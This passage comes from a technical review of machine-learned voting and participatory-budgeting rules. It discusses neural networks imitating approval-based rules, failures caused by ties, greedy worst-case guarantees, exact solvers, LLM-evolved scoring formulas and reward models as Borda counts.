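They also calculate the guarantee for a rule that uses the wrong measure of satisfaction, such as when a city orders projects by votes but wants to maximise the number of approved projects. The guarantee is then also multiplied by the lowest project cost divided by the highest. With a budget of $1,000,000 and projects that cost between $10,000 and $30,000, it falls from 97% to about 32%. These are worst-case figures, but they are consistent with the gap between sequential AV, which scored 0.783 on Warsaw, and greedy selection that accounts for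 cost, which scored above 0.96.

Greedy selection has its own weakness when a project costs nearly the whole budget. In an example from Baychkov and colleagues, 999 of 1,000 voters approve a project that costs the entire budget, and the remaining voter approves a bench that costs 0.05% of it. Relative to the share of the budget each would use, the bench has 2,000 approvals and the large project has 999. Greedy selection therefore funds the bench, and the large project no longer fits. One vs. Many elections also have a project that takes the whole budget, and the AV network handled those almost perfectly. In principle, a network could improve on greedy selection where prices are very uneven, but AV has little need of this because it is already quick to compute exactly.

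For CC and PAV, the studies give no results for a sequential method that divides the gain in score by cost. A strong alternative is the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters and lets the supporters of a project pool their shares to pay for it. It often leaves money unspent, so the 2022 study by Fairstein and colleagues tested a version that spends the rest by applying PAV to the remaining projects. On Warsaw, this version's ratios were 0.997 for welfare and 0.951 for representation, better on both measures than the AV network (0.993 and 0.935) and the PAV network (0.980 and 0.937). Only the CC network reached more voters, but its welfare ratio was much lower.

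### Why more voters can make the task easier

For these rules, going from 100 voters to 10,000 is probably the easy direction, because a large electorate is in one respect more predictable than a small one.

If each voter in a city has a 30% chance of approving a project, independently of the others, the share who approve it will vary around 30% with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/*n*) for *n* voters. That is 5.9 percentage points with 60 voters, 0.8 with 3,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. If a second project has a 33% chance of approval, the 30% project still finishes ahead of it in about a third of elections with 60 voters, and the two tie in about 7%. With 3,000 voters, the 30% project finishes ahead in only about 0.6% of elections, and ties almost never happen.

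A network that imitates a rule has to follow the ballots as cast, so an upset is not an error. Training on small electorates helps because their approval shares scatter widely around the underlying shares, exposing the network to a broad range of profiles. A large electorate from a similar city has shares near the middle of that range. Attention pooling gives the same output when every ballot is repeated 100 times, so extra voters alone do not push the network's internal values outside their range in training.

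Exact ties also become rarer as the number of voters grows. Fairstein and colleagues counted the bundles that share the highest CC score in Euclidean elections. The average was 33.7 with 20 to 100 voters, then fell to 18.2 and 14.7 as elections grew, and reached 2 with 1,000 to 10,000 voters. In the Warsaw votes, it was 1.3. A network that learned CC from examples with dozens of equally good answers is therefore tested on elections that usually have only one or two.

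Close contests still occur in large elections. If 30% of voters approve one project and 30.1% approve another, the gap is still 0.1 percentage points with 10,000 voters, or ten ballots. Choosing the wrong project loses only ten of about 3,000 approvals, which barely changes the welfare ratio. Accuracy on one-winner rules is a stricter measure, because it counts a near miss as a complete failure. Anil and Bao's random rankings are also harder in this respect, because the leads in them shrink as a share of the vote as the number of voters grows.

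The greedy rule is a useful check because it has no training to carry over. In the tests by Thach and colleagues, it too did better on the larger votes, scoring 0.984 compared with 0.964 on the smaller ones. The larger votes may also differ in their prices and projects, so the number of voters may not be the cause. Still, a learned rule that scores well on large real votes may do so partly because those votes are easy for any reasonable method.

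The argument depends on large electorates resembling small ones in everything but size. A bigger district might have more distinct neighbourhoods, or blocs of voters who all support the same list. The Warsaw results are a single average over all 130 votes, so they cannot show whether this matters. Splitting them by number of voters would show whether the networks do worse on the largest votes.

Much else about the Warsaw votes falls within the range of the training data. The Euclidean training elections had 20 to 50 projects, as did the Warsaw votes. Faliszewski and colleagues note that a Warsaw voter may approve up to 15 local projects. In a synthetic election with 36 projects, some voters approve anywhere from 1 to 27, and the others usually approve about 12 to 18.

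Scaling to more projects is likely to be harder than scaling to more voters. An extra voter adds one more ballot to an average, while an extra project competes for the money and doubles the number of possible bundles before the budget rules any out. This network also learns a separate seed for each place on the project list. One could train it on elections with 20 to 30 projects and test it on elections with 40 to 50, which is still within its limit, but the seeds for the later places would not have been trained on real projects. The flat results for larger electorates don't show how well the network would perform in that test.

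## Ties, duplicate projects and a floor under the worst case

The results so far come mostly from elections with few ties. Fairstein and colleagues also tested their networks on the two Trade-Off families, where a great many bundles tie for the best CC score. In those elections, the network trained on CC outcomes reached fewer voters than a program that funds projects at random. The table shows average representation ratios.

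| Test elections | CC network, implicit training | CC network, explicit training | Random choice | Sequential CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-Off AV, smaller | 0.649 | 0.694 | 0.715 | 1 |
| Trade-Off AV, larger | 0.681 | 0.691 | 0.715 | 1 |
| Trade-Off CC, smaller | 0.476 | 0.706 | 0.839 | 1 |
| Trade-Off CC, larger | 0.388 | 0.779 | 0.877 | 1 |

The network had trained on elections from both families. These elections are also easy. All projects cost the same, and Fairstein and colleagues say that a person could spot the best outcome by eye. Sequential CC, the greedy baseline, finds a best bundle every time.

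The PAV network has a similar problem on Trade-Off AV, where its ratio on the smaller elections is 0.637, compared with 0.919 for exact PAV. The AV network performs well because AV rarely has more than one best bundle.

The published errors understate the failure because Fairstein and colleagues again divide by eleven datasets when only four are in the comparison. Dividing by four raises the CC network's error in representation from 0.281 to 0.467 with implicit training, and from 0.171 to 0.285 with explicit training.

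### How many bundles tie

CC always has a single best bundle in One vs. Many elections. In the Trade-Off families, it has far more best bundles than even the average of 33.7 in the smallest Euclidean elections.

In Trade-Off AV, CC funds one project for each group of voters, and it can be any of the group's projects. Seven groups with seven projects each therefore give 7⁷ = 823,543 best bundles. Fairstein and colleagues report up to 10⁸ in training and 10¹⁶ in testing, which is more than the group sizes they describe allow. In Trade-Off CC, a budget for *n* projects gives *n*² best bundles, because there are *n* choices for the bloc's project and *n* for the outside voter who gets nothing. That is at most 576, which fits the reported figure of up to 1,000.

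CC is prone to ties outside these puzzles too. *Ties in Multiwinner Approval Voting* (2023) compares several approval rules on elections with 30 candidates and five seats, including some elections built from real budget ballots. CC generally had the most ties. It gives no credit for a second winning project that a voter approves, so many swaps leave its score unchanged.

### What a network learns from tied examples

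Implicit training accepts only the solver's bundle, even when others tie with it. Suppose a project of a certain kind appears in the solver's bundle in a share *p* of otherwise similar elections. If nothing in the ballots shows when the solver will include it, the network has to give it the same output *q* each time. The average loss on that project is

−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

which is lowest at *q* = *p*. Cross-entropy thus teaches the network the average of the solver's answers, and that average need not resemble any of them.

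Trade-Off CC shows how badly this can turn out. In the earlier example with a bloc of 15 voters and ten outside voters, every best CC bundle funds one of the bloc's ten shared projects and nine of the ten outside projects, which have one supporter each. If the solver picks evenly among the 100 best bundles, each of the bloc's projects appears in 10% of them and each outside project in 90%, so the outputs that minimize cross-entropy are 0.1 and 0.9. Greedy selection then funds all ten outside projects and none of the bloc's. This bundle reaches 10 voters out of a possible 24, a ratio of 0.417.

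Random choice funds five projects of each kind on average. One project is enough to reach the whole bloc, so random choice reaches about 20 voters, a ratio of 0.833. The published averages over many such elections are 0.476 for the network and 0.839 for random choice, each close to its predicted value.

The approvals also imply that the network often leaves the bloc without any project. In the example, any full bundle with at least one of the bloc's projects collects at least 24 of a possible 150 approvals (0.16), as exact CC's bundle does. On the smaller elections, exact CC has an average welfare ratio of 0.165, but the network's is only 0.095.

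In Trade-Off AV, the averages don't distinguish between projects. With four groups of voters that each approve four projects, every project appears in a quarter of the best bundles, so the ideal output is 0.25 for all 16. Small accidental differences between the outputs then determine which projects are funded, so the result is not far from random choice.

A solver can also systematically favour some tied bundles over others. Fairstein and colleagues found in 2022 that, on one synthetic dataset, the commercial solver Gurobi returned only those CC bundles that had many approvals, "for unclear reasons". They had to add a penalty to the objective to obtain the others. This cannot explain the Trade-Off CC result, because all the best bundles there collect the same number of approvals. In other elections, a network trained on such answers would learn the solver's bias along with the rule.

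### Why explicit training helps only partly

Explicit training avoids the averaging because it does not use the solver's bundle. It raises the representation ratio from 0.476 to 0.706 on the smaller Trade-Off CC elections, but random choice still does better on all four datasets.

In the example with 24 reachable voters, the published scores roughly match those from funding eight of the bloc's projects and two outside ones. Seven of the eight bloc projects reach no additional voters. The whole bundle reaches 17 voters and collects 122 approvals, which gives ratios of 0.708 for representation and 0.813 for welfare, compared with reported averages of 0.706 and 0.805.

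The loss formula probably contributes to this because, as printed, it has no penalty for overspending. If the network gave all 20 projects an output of 1, they would cost twice the budget, yet the representation loss would be only about 0.02. Greedy selection would then have to choose among projects with equal scores, and training would not have taught the network which ones to drop.

### Why a neutral network cannot separate duplicates

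Neutrality causes a further problem that changing the loss does not solve. Suppose there are two seats, five voters approve *a₁* and *a₂*, and four voters approve *b₁* and *b₂*. CC and PAV both elect one *a* and one *b*, so every voter has a representative.

If we swap the names of *a₁* and *a₂*, the ballots don't change, because the same five voters approve both. The network therefore gives the same scores as before. But neutrality requires the scores of *a₁* and *a₂* to swap too, so the two scores must be equal. The same argument applies to *b₁* and *b₂*.

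If the *a* candidates score higher, picking the top two scores elects both of them and represents five of the nine voters. If the *b* candidates score higher, it represents four. The outcome can include one of each only when all four scores are equal, and then it depends on how the program breaks the tie. A random pair does better, representing 7.5 voters on average, because four of the six possible pairs represent all nine voters, one represents five and one represents four.

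The loss grows with the number of seats. Suppose there are ten seats, and ten groups of slightly different sizes each approve ten candidates, with no overlap. A neutral network that gives the groups different scores elects all ten candidates of one group and represents about a tenth of the voters. More training cannot help, because the proof holds for any weights.

*When GNNs meet symmetry in ILPs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version for networks that predict solutions to integer linear programs. If swapping some variables leaves a program unchanged, a network with the matching symmetry must give those variables equal outputs. As *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) explains, the full set of best answers can have a symmetry that no single answer has. In the nine-voter election, swapping *a₁* and *a₂* turns the pair *a₁*, *b₁* into *a₂*, *b₁*, but the set of four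 best pairs stays the same.

The network of Li and colleagues is neutral by construction, so the proof would apply directly if someone used its scores to fill several seats. The proof does not strictly apply to the budget network of Fairstein and colleagues, which has separate weights for each place on the project list and can therefore score duplicates differently. But those weights distinguish projects only by their position on the list, and the closer training brings the network to neutrality, the less they can separate duplicates.

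Exact duplicates must be rare in a vote with thousands of ballots. Near-duplicates, such as two playgrounds in the same neighbourhood, seem more likely. *Multiset-Equivariant Set Prediction with Approximate Implicit Differentiation* (2021) points out that a continuous network that cannot separate equal items also has difficulty separating similar ones. To fund one playground and reject the other, such a network would need scores that change sharply when a few ballots change.

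### Ways to break the ties

The most direct remedy is to choose projects one at a time. After electing *a₁*, the program marks its five supporters as represented and runs the network again. The two *a* candidates no longer look alike, and electing *a₂* would represent no new voters, while electing either *b* would represent four more. The first-round tie between *a₁* and *a₂* is harmless because either will do. But a network that works this way has to beat the greedy rule, which does the same thing without training.

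So far the evidence on that is mixed. In *A Benchmark Study of Deep-RL Methods for Maximum Coverage Problems over Graphs*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested five learned methods, several of which build their answer item by item, on maximum coverage, which is CC with equal costs. A fast version of greedy consistently beat all five, and Liang and colleagues criticise the original studies for leaving it out of their comparisons. A newer method in *Geometric Algorithms for Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints* (2025), which trains directly on coverage without solved examples, outperforms greedy on several benchmarks. The same paper reports that another method, UCOM2, did as well or better when random noise or zeros replaced its network's output, so most of its performance came from its greedy final step.

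Breaking ties at random helps only when the tied scores include projects for different voters. In the nine-voter election, it has no effect if both *a* candidates score slightly above both *b* candidates. Adding a random number to each project's input is more useful, because duplicates then differ before the network scores them. Chen and colleagues tested this on a steel production problem with about 23,000 variables. On the half of the variables the network was most certain about, adding random numbers reduced the error from 57.7 to 34.7. Identifying each set of interchangeable variables and numbering its members in random order reduced it to 1.5. In an election, such numbers would make the outcome partly random, so a city would have to draw them in public or fix them before the vote.

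Another approach changes the training labels.

- Caiata and colleagues break ties in alphabetical order after renaming the candidates at random. The labels then follow a pattern that a network can learn, but the pattern favours candidates early in the list.
- *Learning Hard Optimization Problems* (2021) proposes generating labels so that similar problems get similar solutions.
- *SymILO* (2024) lets the choice among equivalent solutions change during training, so that the network learns from labels that suit it.

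Choosing the label nearest to the network's current output can also lead it to learn a worse rule than it could have. *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (2020) gives an example with ten training cases, four of which accept either of two answers. A rule that fits all ten cases exists, but the early guesses on those four lead the learner to a rule that gets another case wrong.

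Better labels cannot help a neutral network with exact duplicates, because every correct label gives *a₁* and *a₂* different values. Explicit training fails on them for a related reason. If all four candidates in the nine-voter election have an output of 0.5, the outputs add up to two seats, and the outputs for each voter's approved candidates add up to 1. The representation loss is then about 0.05, which is close to the minimum, even though a tiny difference in scores would be enough to elect two duplicates. The outputs describe a sensible mixture of committees, and the failure occurs when the program picks the candidates with the top scores.

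Some recent methods therefore replace that last step. *Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles* (2026) describes one that breaks the network's outputs down into several feasible sets and returns the one with the highest coverage. Four outputs of 0.5 could become the pairs {*a₁*, *b₁*} and {*a₂*, *b₂*}, either of which is a best committee. But they could also become {*a₁*, *a₂*} and {*b₁*, *b₂*}, so the result still depends on how the program splits them.

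### A guarantee from running greedy alongside

Fairstein and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has no worst-case guarantee. Anyone who can compute the target rule's score can add one. The program runs the network and the greedy rule on the same ballots, scores both bundles under CC or PAV, and keeps the better one, so the result never scores below the greedy rule's bundle.

With equal costs, greedy always achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible score, or about 63%. Suppose there are *k* seats and the current committee scores below the best possible. Adding all *k* members of a best committee would close the gap. Under CC and PAV, a candidate adds no more to a larger committee than to a smaller one, so at least one of those members would close at least 1/*k* of the gap alone. Greedy picks the candidate that adds the most, so each round closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining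 gap. After *k* rounds, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of the best score, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

For two seats the guarantee is 75%, so greedy must represent at least seven voters in the nine-voter election, and it represents all nine. The neutral network represents at most five unless its scores tie, so it has no such guarantee by itself. Liang and colleagues note that no fast method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e for maximum coverage unless P = NP. That would mean fast methods exist for every problem in a large class that researchers believe to be hard.

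On the Trade-Off elections, keeping the better bundle would raise the CC network's representation ratio to 1, because sequential CC always reaches 1 there. On Warsaw, the average would be at least the network's 0.964, and higher if sequential CC, which averages 0.950, finds a better bundle than the network in some elections.

The guarantee covers only the score that the program compares, so a bundle with a high PAV score may still fail a proportionality axiom. Because the method needs a formula for that score, it also cannot provide a guarantee for a rule learned from a committee's hand-picked examples.

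### When projects have different costs

Greedy loses its guarantee when costs vary. The 2022 study by Fairstein and colleagues includes an example in which two voters approve a project that takes the whole budget, while many cheap projects that would together fit the budget have one supporter each. Sequential PAV ignores cost, so it funds the expensive project. With 100 cheap projects, it reaches two voters when it could have reached 100.

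Dividing each project's gain by its cost fixes this case but not every case, as the earlier example of the bench and the far more popular large project shows. The usual solution is to choose whichever scores higher, greedy's bundle or the best single affordable project. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) proves that this choice always achieves at least 42.9% of the best possible score, and that no higher figure holds for every election.

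| Costs | Rule to run alongside the network | Guaranteed share of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Greedy | 63.2% |
| Any | Greedy by gain per unit of cost | None |
| Any | The same, or the best single project if it scores higher | 42.9% |
| Any | The same, trying the best extra project at every stage | 50% |
| None above 10% of the budget | Greedy by gain per unit of cost | 59.3% |
| Any | Greedy started from every affordable pair | 63.2% |

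The last row comes from *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021), and it means a city can get the full 1 − 1/e guarantee even when projects have unequal costs. A list of 36 projects has only 630 pairs, so the extra work is small.

The guarantee in the third row depends on details of the program. Baliga and colleagues show that it falls to 35.8% if greedy stops at the first project it cannot afford instead of skipping it. Their worst case also requires an expensive project. It has two that each cost about 46% of the budget, and many cheap projects take parts of their support until neither expensive one fits. A city whose most expensive project costs a tenth of the budget is far from this case.

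These percentages hold for every election, but a particular election usually allows a much higher guarantee. When costs are equal, the best possible score is at most the current score plus the sum of the *k* largest gains from adding one candidate alone. Once greedy has elected *a₁* and *b₁* in the nine-voter election, no other candidate would raise the score, so this bound proves that nine is the best possible. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) derives a similar bound for unequal costs and reports that it typically guarantees a much higher percentage than the worst-case figure. A city could publish the guaranteed percentage with the result.

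### When an exact solver is enough

Many elections can be solved exactly, so they need neither a network nor a guarantee. With 13 projects, a program can check all 8,192 possible bundles. *Bridging in Participatory Budgeting* (Neoh, Chooi and colleagues, 2026) studies 338 real budget votes with at most 13 projects and up to 10,000 voters, and compares outcomes with the exact AV and CC optima. With 36 projects there are about 69 billion bundles, including those over budget, so the program needs a solver.

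CC has a short formulation as an integer linear program. Let *xⱼ* be 1 if project *j* gets funding and 0 if it does not, and let *zᵢ* be a number between 0 and 1 for each voter. The solver maximises Σᵢ *zᵢ* under two conditions:

- the total cost Σⱼ *cⱼxⱼ* stays within the budget
- each *zᵢ* is at most the sum of *xⱼ* over the projects that voter *i* approves

The solver makes yes-or-no decisions only about the projects. Once it has fixed those, each voter's value follows immediately, so a large electorate need not make the problem hard.

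Planners solve the same problem when they place facilities under a budget to cover as many customers as possible. *Solving Very Large Scale Covering Location Problems using Branch-and Benders-Cuts* (Ljubic, 2020) describes a method that handles the few facilities separately from the many customers. The method finds optimal solutions "very quickly" on benchmarks with up to 20 million customers. *Benders decomposition for the large-scale probabilistic set covering problem* (2025) cites exact solutions to the related problem of covering a required number of customers at the lowest cost, with 100 facilities and up to 40 million customers. A vote with 50 projects and 10,000 voters is far smaller, although approval ballots may have a less convenient structure than customers on a map.

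Results were worse in the older experiments in *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* (2013), where an open-source solver was slow even on small Chamberlin-Courant elections and its running time grew exponentially with the number of voters. The choice of solver and formulation therefore matters a lot.

PAV needs more variables because a voter's second and third projects also count. The covering results do not carry over to it automatically, but the exact Warsaw results show that a solver can handle PAV at that size too. The solver finds the rule's actual outcome, while the network only approximates it and may fail when projects have similar supporters.

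A solver still needs a tie-breaking rule, or details of its implementation will determine which of the best bundles wins. A city that uses CC could have the solver find the highest number of voters a bundle can represent, then pick the bundle with the most approvals among those that reach that number. A public lottery could settle any remaining ties.

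## Training for a goal instead of a known rule

An exact solver needs a formula, but organisers may want a compromise between AV and CC that they can't write as one. Researchers have found several ways to train a network towards such a goal, and these differ in who chooses the goal. The next sections cover training for fewer axiom violations or for resistance to strategic voting, which raises separate problems.

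### Mixing the answers of two rules

Fairstein and colleagues imagine a committee in which a share *p* of the members support AV and the rest support CC. They labelled a share *p* of the training elections with AV's bundle and the others with CC's, and trained a network on the mixture. For comparison, they had a solver maximise a weighted sum directly:

*p* × (total approvals) + (1 − *p*) × (voters with at least one approved project)

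As *p* rises, both methods move from CC towards AV along similar curves. The solver's trade-off is best at the start, where raising *p* from 0 to 0.1 increases welfare by as much as 10% and reduces representation by about 1%. Some of this gain probably comes from breaking ties, because even a tiny weight on approvals makes the solver choose the most popular of the many bundles that tie for best under CC.

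At *p* = 0.3, the solver's average welfare and representation match those of exact PAV. Among the networks, the one trained with *p* = 0.3 also comes closest to PAV. Fairstein and colleagues present this as a data-driven rationale for PAV, but arithmetic explains much of it. Under the weighted sum, a voter's first funded project counts 1 and every later one counts *p*. At *p* = 0.3, a voter with five funded projects contributes 2.2 points, compared with 2.28 under PAV. With six, the figures are 2.5 and 2.45. For voters with up to seven funded projects, the two scores differ by at most a quarter of a point.

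The two rules can still choose different winners, as Fairstein and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there are two seats, ten voters approve *a* and *b*, and four approve only *c*. PAV elects *a* and *b*, with 15 points against 14 for *a* and *c*. The weighted sum gives *a* and *b* only 13 points, so it elects *a* and *c*. Now suppose there are ten seats, 100 voters approve the same ten candidates, and 20 voters approve one other candidate. PAV elects the 20 voters' candidate, because giving the larger group a tenth seat adds only 10 points. Under the weighted sum that seat adds 30 points, so the 100 voters' candidates win all ten seats. Compared with PAV, the weighted sum produces more representation and less welfare in the first election, and the reverse in the second, so the differences can cancel out in an average.

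Cross-entropy averages mixed labels as it averages tied answers, and the average of two committees need not be a compromise between them. In the earlier three-seat example with 66, 33 and one voters, AV elects *a*, *b* and *c*, while CC elects *d*, *e* and one of the other three. If the solver chooses evenly among CC's tied committees, *d* and *e* each have an average label of 1 − *p*, while *a*, *b* and *c* each have *p* + (1 − *p*)/3. The top three scores give CC's committee when *p* is below 0.4 and AV's when it is above. No value of *p* reliably produces *a*, *b* and *d*, the committee that PAV chooses and that the weighted sum chooses for every *p* between about 0.02 and 0.5.

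A network that learned both rules perfectly would therefore switch from one camp to the other in each election. The curve is probably smooth because it averages over many elections that switch at different points, and because the learning is imperfect. Fairstein and colleagues give figures for the half-and-half mixture but not for *p* = 0.3.

| Rule | Warsaw: welfare | Warsaw: representation | One vs. Many, smaller: welfare | One vs. Many, smaller: representation |
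|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV network | 0.993 | 0.935 | 0.999 | 0.824 |
| Half-and-half network | 0.984 | 0.933 | 0.970 | 0.962 |
| CC network | 0.883 | 0.964 | 0.942 | 0.997 |
| Exact PAV | 0.979 | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.989 |

On One vs. Many, the mixture falls between the two pure networks. But on Warsaw, it gets fewer approvals and reaches slightly fewer voters than the AV network, so a city would gain nothing from using it.

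Whoever labels the examples picks the goal, as the researchers did here by setting *p*. When both camps can state their aims as formulas, the weighted sum is the better tool, because a council can debate the value of *p* in public and a solver can then optimize the sum.

### Training on utilities that voters never report

Anil and Bao start from a goal that has a formula, but the formula requires utilities that are missing from the ballots. Their oracle labels the training elections using these utilities, which the network never receives.

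When welfare is the sum of utilities, the best rule on average is the scoring rule whose points are the average utilities at each position. If every division of a voter's utility among *m* candidates is equally likely, position *k* is worth

*s*ₖ = (1/*m*) × (1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/*m*)

For three candidates the values are about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. Rescaled so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0, second place is worth 1/3, between plurality's 0 and Borda's 1/2. In the earlier nine-voter election, B then wins with 4.33 points, against 4 for A and 3.67 for C. If voters instead put nearly all their utility on one favourite, second place is worth almost nothing, the best rule approaches plurality, and A wins. The ballots are the same in both cases, so the winner depends on what the researcher assumes, before anyone votes, about how strongly people feel.

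Anil and Bao tried three such assumptions. The table shows how often each rule found the candidate with the highest sum of utilities.

| Rule | Uniform | Polarised | Indecisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph isomorphism network | 69% | 68% | 70% |
| Set Transformer | 68% | 67% | 70% |
| Best scoring rule | 65% | 65% | 67% |
| Borda | 56% | 50% | 61% |
| Copeland | 52% | 48% | 56% |
| Plurality | 42% | 47% | 39% |

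A scoring rule, which is only a short list of numbers, can achieve most of the networks' advantage over Borda. Under the uniform assumption, the graph network beats Borda by 13 percentage points, and the best scoring rule beats it by nine.

Anil and Bao explain that the networks beat the supposedly optimal scoring rule because that rule maximises average welfare, whereas the table shows how often each rule picks the best candidate. Suppose that, given the rankings, candidate X has a 60% chance of a welfare of 10 and a 40% chance of 0, while Y is certain to have 9. Choosing X finds the best candidate more often, but choosing Y gives higher average welfare, 9 rather than 6. A network trained to name the best candidate learns to choose X.

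Anil and Bao's other goal also penalises inequality. Write *W* for the sum of a candidate's utilities, *n* for the number of voters and *u*_min for the utility of the least happy voter. The penalised welfare can be written as

(1 − λ)*W* + λ*n* × *u*_min

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary sum, and with λ = 1 only the least happy voter matters. Someone has to choose λ, and data cannot determine the right value. On this goal, the Set Transformer's lead over Borda was widest with polarised utilities, where it scored 68% to Borda's 51%. With indecisive voters, three of the four networks scored 54% or 55%, barely above Borda's 53%.

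Anil and Bao do not report how the best scoring rule for the plain sum performs on this second goal. That comparison matters because much of the gain over Borda may again come from fitting the points to the distribution of utilities.

### Rewarding near misses

Li and colleagues address the mismatch between finding the best candidate and raising welfare. Their network outputs a probability *p*(*c*) for each candidate *c*, and their loss is the expected welfare with a minus sign in front:

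loss = −Σ *p*(*c*) × welfare(*c*)

Suppose three candidates have welfare 10, 9.9 and 2, and a network gives the best one a probability of only 0.1. Cross-entropy is 2.3 whether the remaining 0.9 goes to the second candidate or the third. The welfare loss is −9.91 if it goes to the second and −2.8 if it goes to the third, so training on this loss pushes the network strongly away from the third candidate and only weakly away from the second. In the example with X and Y, the welfare loss favours Y.

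Li and colleagues trained their graph network with both losses on artificial elections and on MovieLens film ratings. On MovieLens, the training elections had 10 to 25 voters and 3 to 7 candidates, and the final tests had 45 voters and 15 candidates. When the network received only rankings, the welfare loss led to higher welfare, while cross-entropy often led to higher accuracy in picking the best candidate. When the network received the utilities, the two losses did about equally well, as one would expect, because the best candidate is then no longer uncertain.

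The welfare results appear only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. The comparison is also between two ways of training the same network, so it doesn't show whether either beats the best scoring rule, which needs no training given an assumed distribution of utilities.

The three welfare measures in these experiments can disagree completely. Suppose three voters have these utilities:

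| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | **1.9** | 0.081 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 | **0.168** | 0.4 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.125 | **0.5** |

X has the highest sum, Y has the highest product (Nash welfare), and Z has the highest minimum (Rawlsian welfare). The designer picks one of these measures before training starts, and the voters' rankings don't affect that choice.

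The product also requires utilities that are never negative. In one of the artificial datasets, utility is 1 minus the distance between voter and candidate in a unit cube, where distances can reach 1.73, so utility can fall to -0.73. As printed, the formula would let the negative utilities of two very unhappy voters multiply to a positive number. Li and colleagues do not say how they handled this.

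### Rules written as short programs

Thach and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a description of the budgeting problem and asked it for a Python function that scores each project using its cost, the budget and the ballots. A greedy procedure then builds the bundle by adding projects, highest score first, and skipping any that no longer fit the budget.

The search keeps 20 rules at a time. To produce new ones, it gives the language model two existing rules and prompts it for something totally different, or gives it one rule and prompts it for a revision. It then keeps the best 20 of the old and new rules, and repeats the process for 20 rounds. A run typically takes half an hour, whereas the network of Fairstein and colleagues trained for seven days.

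The search has to balance welfare against fairness. For any set of projects, the voters who approve every project in it have a claim to the satisfaction that set would give them if their share of the electorate is at least the set's share of the budget. The fairness score is the fraction of that satisfaction the worst-off member of the group receives, capped at 1 and averaged over all such groups. On each training vote, a rule is scored by its welfare ratio, minus 1 if its fairness score falls below a threshold. Thach and colleagues set the threshold at the fairness score of the fairest existing rule.

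They trained on 74 American votes with fewer than 1,000 voters each. One of the three runs, with satisfaction measured by the money spent on projects a voter approves, produced this formula:

score = √(approvals / voters) / (1 + cost / budget)

Taking the square root of every project's score does not change their order, so the formula ranks projects by approvals divided by (1 + cost/budget)². If 36% of voters approve a project that costs almost nothing, a project costing a tenth of the budget needs about 44% to outrank it, and one costing half the budget needs more than 81%. A project costing the whole budget cannot outrank it, because it would need more than 144%.

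Thach and colleagues then tested the evolved rules on the 133 small and 225 large votes from the earlier test of greedy selection. Each score below is an average over all three runs for that measure of satisfaction, not the score of the printed formula alone. The equal shares rows use a version that spends leftover money greedily.

| Satisfaction means | Rule | Small: welfare | Small: fairness | Large: welfare | Large: fairness |
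|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | Evolved rules | 0.802 | 0.940 | 0.814 | 0.901 |
| Money spent | Equal shares | 0.780 | 0.938 | 0.797 | 0.927 |
| Money spent | Greedy | 0.978 | 0.750 | 0.971 | 0.686 |
| Number of projects | Evolved rules | 0.975 | 0.956 | 0.986 | 0.941 |
| Number of projects | Equal shares | 0.966 | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.964 |
| Number of projects | Greedy | 0.964 | 0.962 | 0.984 | 0.967 |

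The evolved rules keep their welfare on larger votes but lose some fairness. Their fairness score falls by 0.039 under the first measure and 0.015 under the second, and on large votes it is below that of equal shares under both. Thach and colleagues describe the degree of fairness as similar. When satisfaction means the number of projects, the evolved rules score only 0.002 higher than the greedy rule in welfare on large votes, and 0.026 lower in fairness.

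The source of the training votes affects the result more than their size does. When Thach and colleagues trained on 100 Euclidean elections instead of American votes, the rules for the first measure reached a welfare of 0.884 and a fairness of 0.863 on the small real votes. The threshold probably explains the shift. Existing rules score at most about 0.78 for fairness on Euclidean elections, so a threshold taken from them is much lower. The choice of training data unintentionally made fairness matter less.

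A readable rule makes it possible to notice such things. The printed formula works for any number of voters or projects, and anyone can see that an extra approval never lowers a project's score. Anyone can also see its main weakness, which is that it ranks projects by approvals alone, as AV does, when they all cost the same. In the example with 66, 33 and one voters, it would give all three seats to the majority. The formula ignores who approves which projects, so its fairness on real votes probably comes from favouring cheap projects, which leaves money for more groups. Finding an equivalent weakness in a network would require searching through many elections.

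Reading the code can also expose errors. For ballots on which voters give projects points, Thach and colleagues print a rule that is described as including the "top N projects" in the final selection. In the code, N is the number of voters, which normally exceeds the number of projects, and the step only raises negative scores to zero. This doesn't guarantee any project a place, and it creates ties among weak projects. The rules for these ballots still did well on 122 large votes, with a welfare of 0.972 and a fairness of 0.993, so the test scores would not have revealed the mistake.

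### Reward models as Borda counts

Chatbot developers also aggregate preferences, usually without thinking of it as voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two responses they prefer. A reward model learns to give each response a score that predicts these choices, and developers train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this procedure ranks responses by their Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model free to give any response any score. The standard model predicts that *a* beats *b* with probability σ(*r*ₐ − *r*_b), where *r* is the score and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). At the scores that fit the data best,

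Σ_b σ(*r*ₐ − *r*_b) = Σ_b (share of people who prefer *a* to *b*)

for every response *a*. The left side is the predicted number of wins, which rises with *r*ₐ. A higher score therefore goes with a larger total share of wins, and that total is the Borda count up to a change of scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that a unique solution exists and leaves the order the same.

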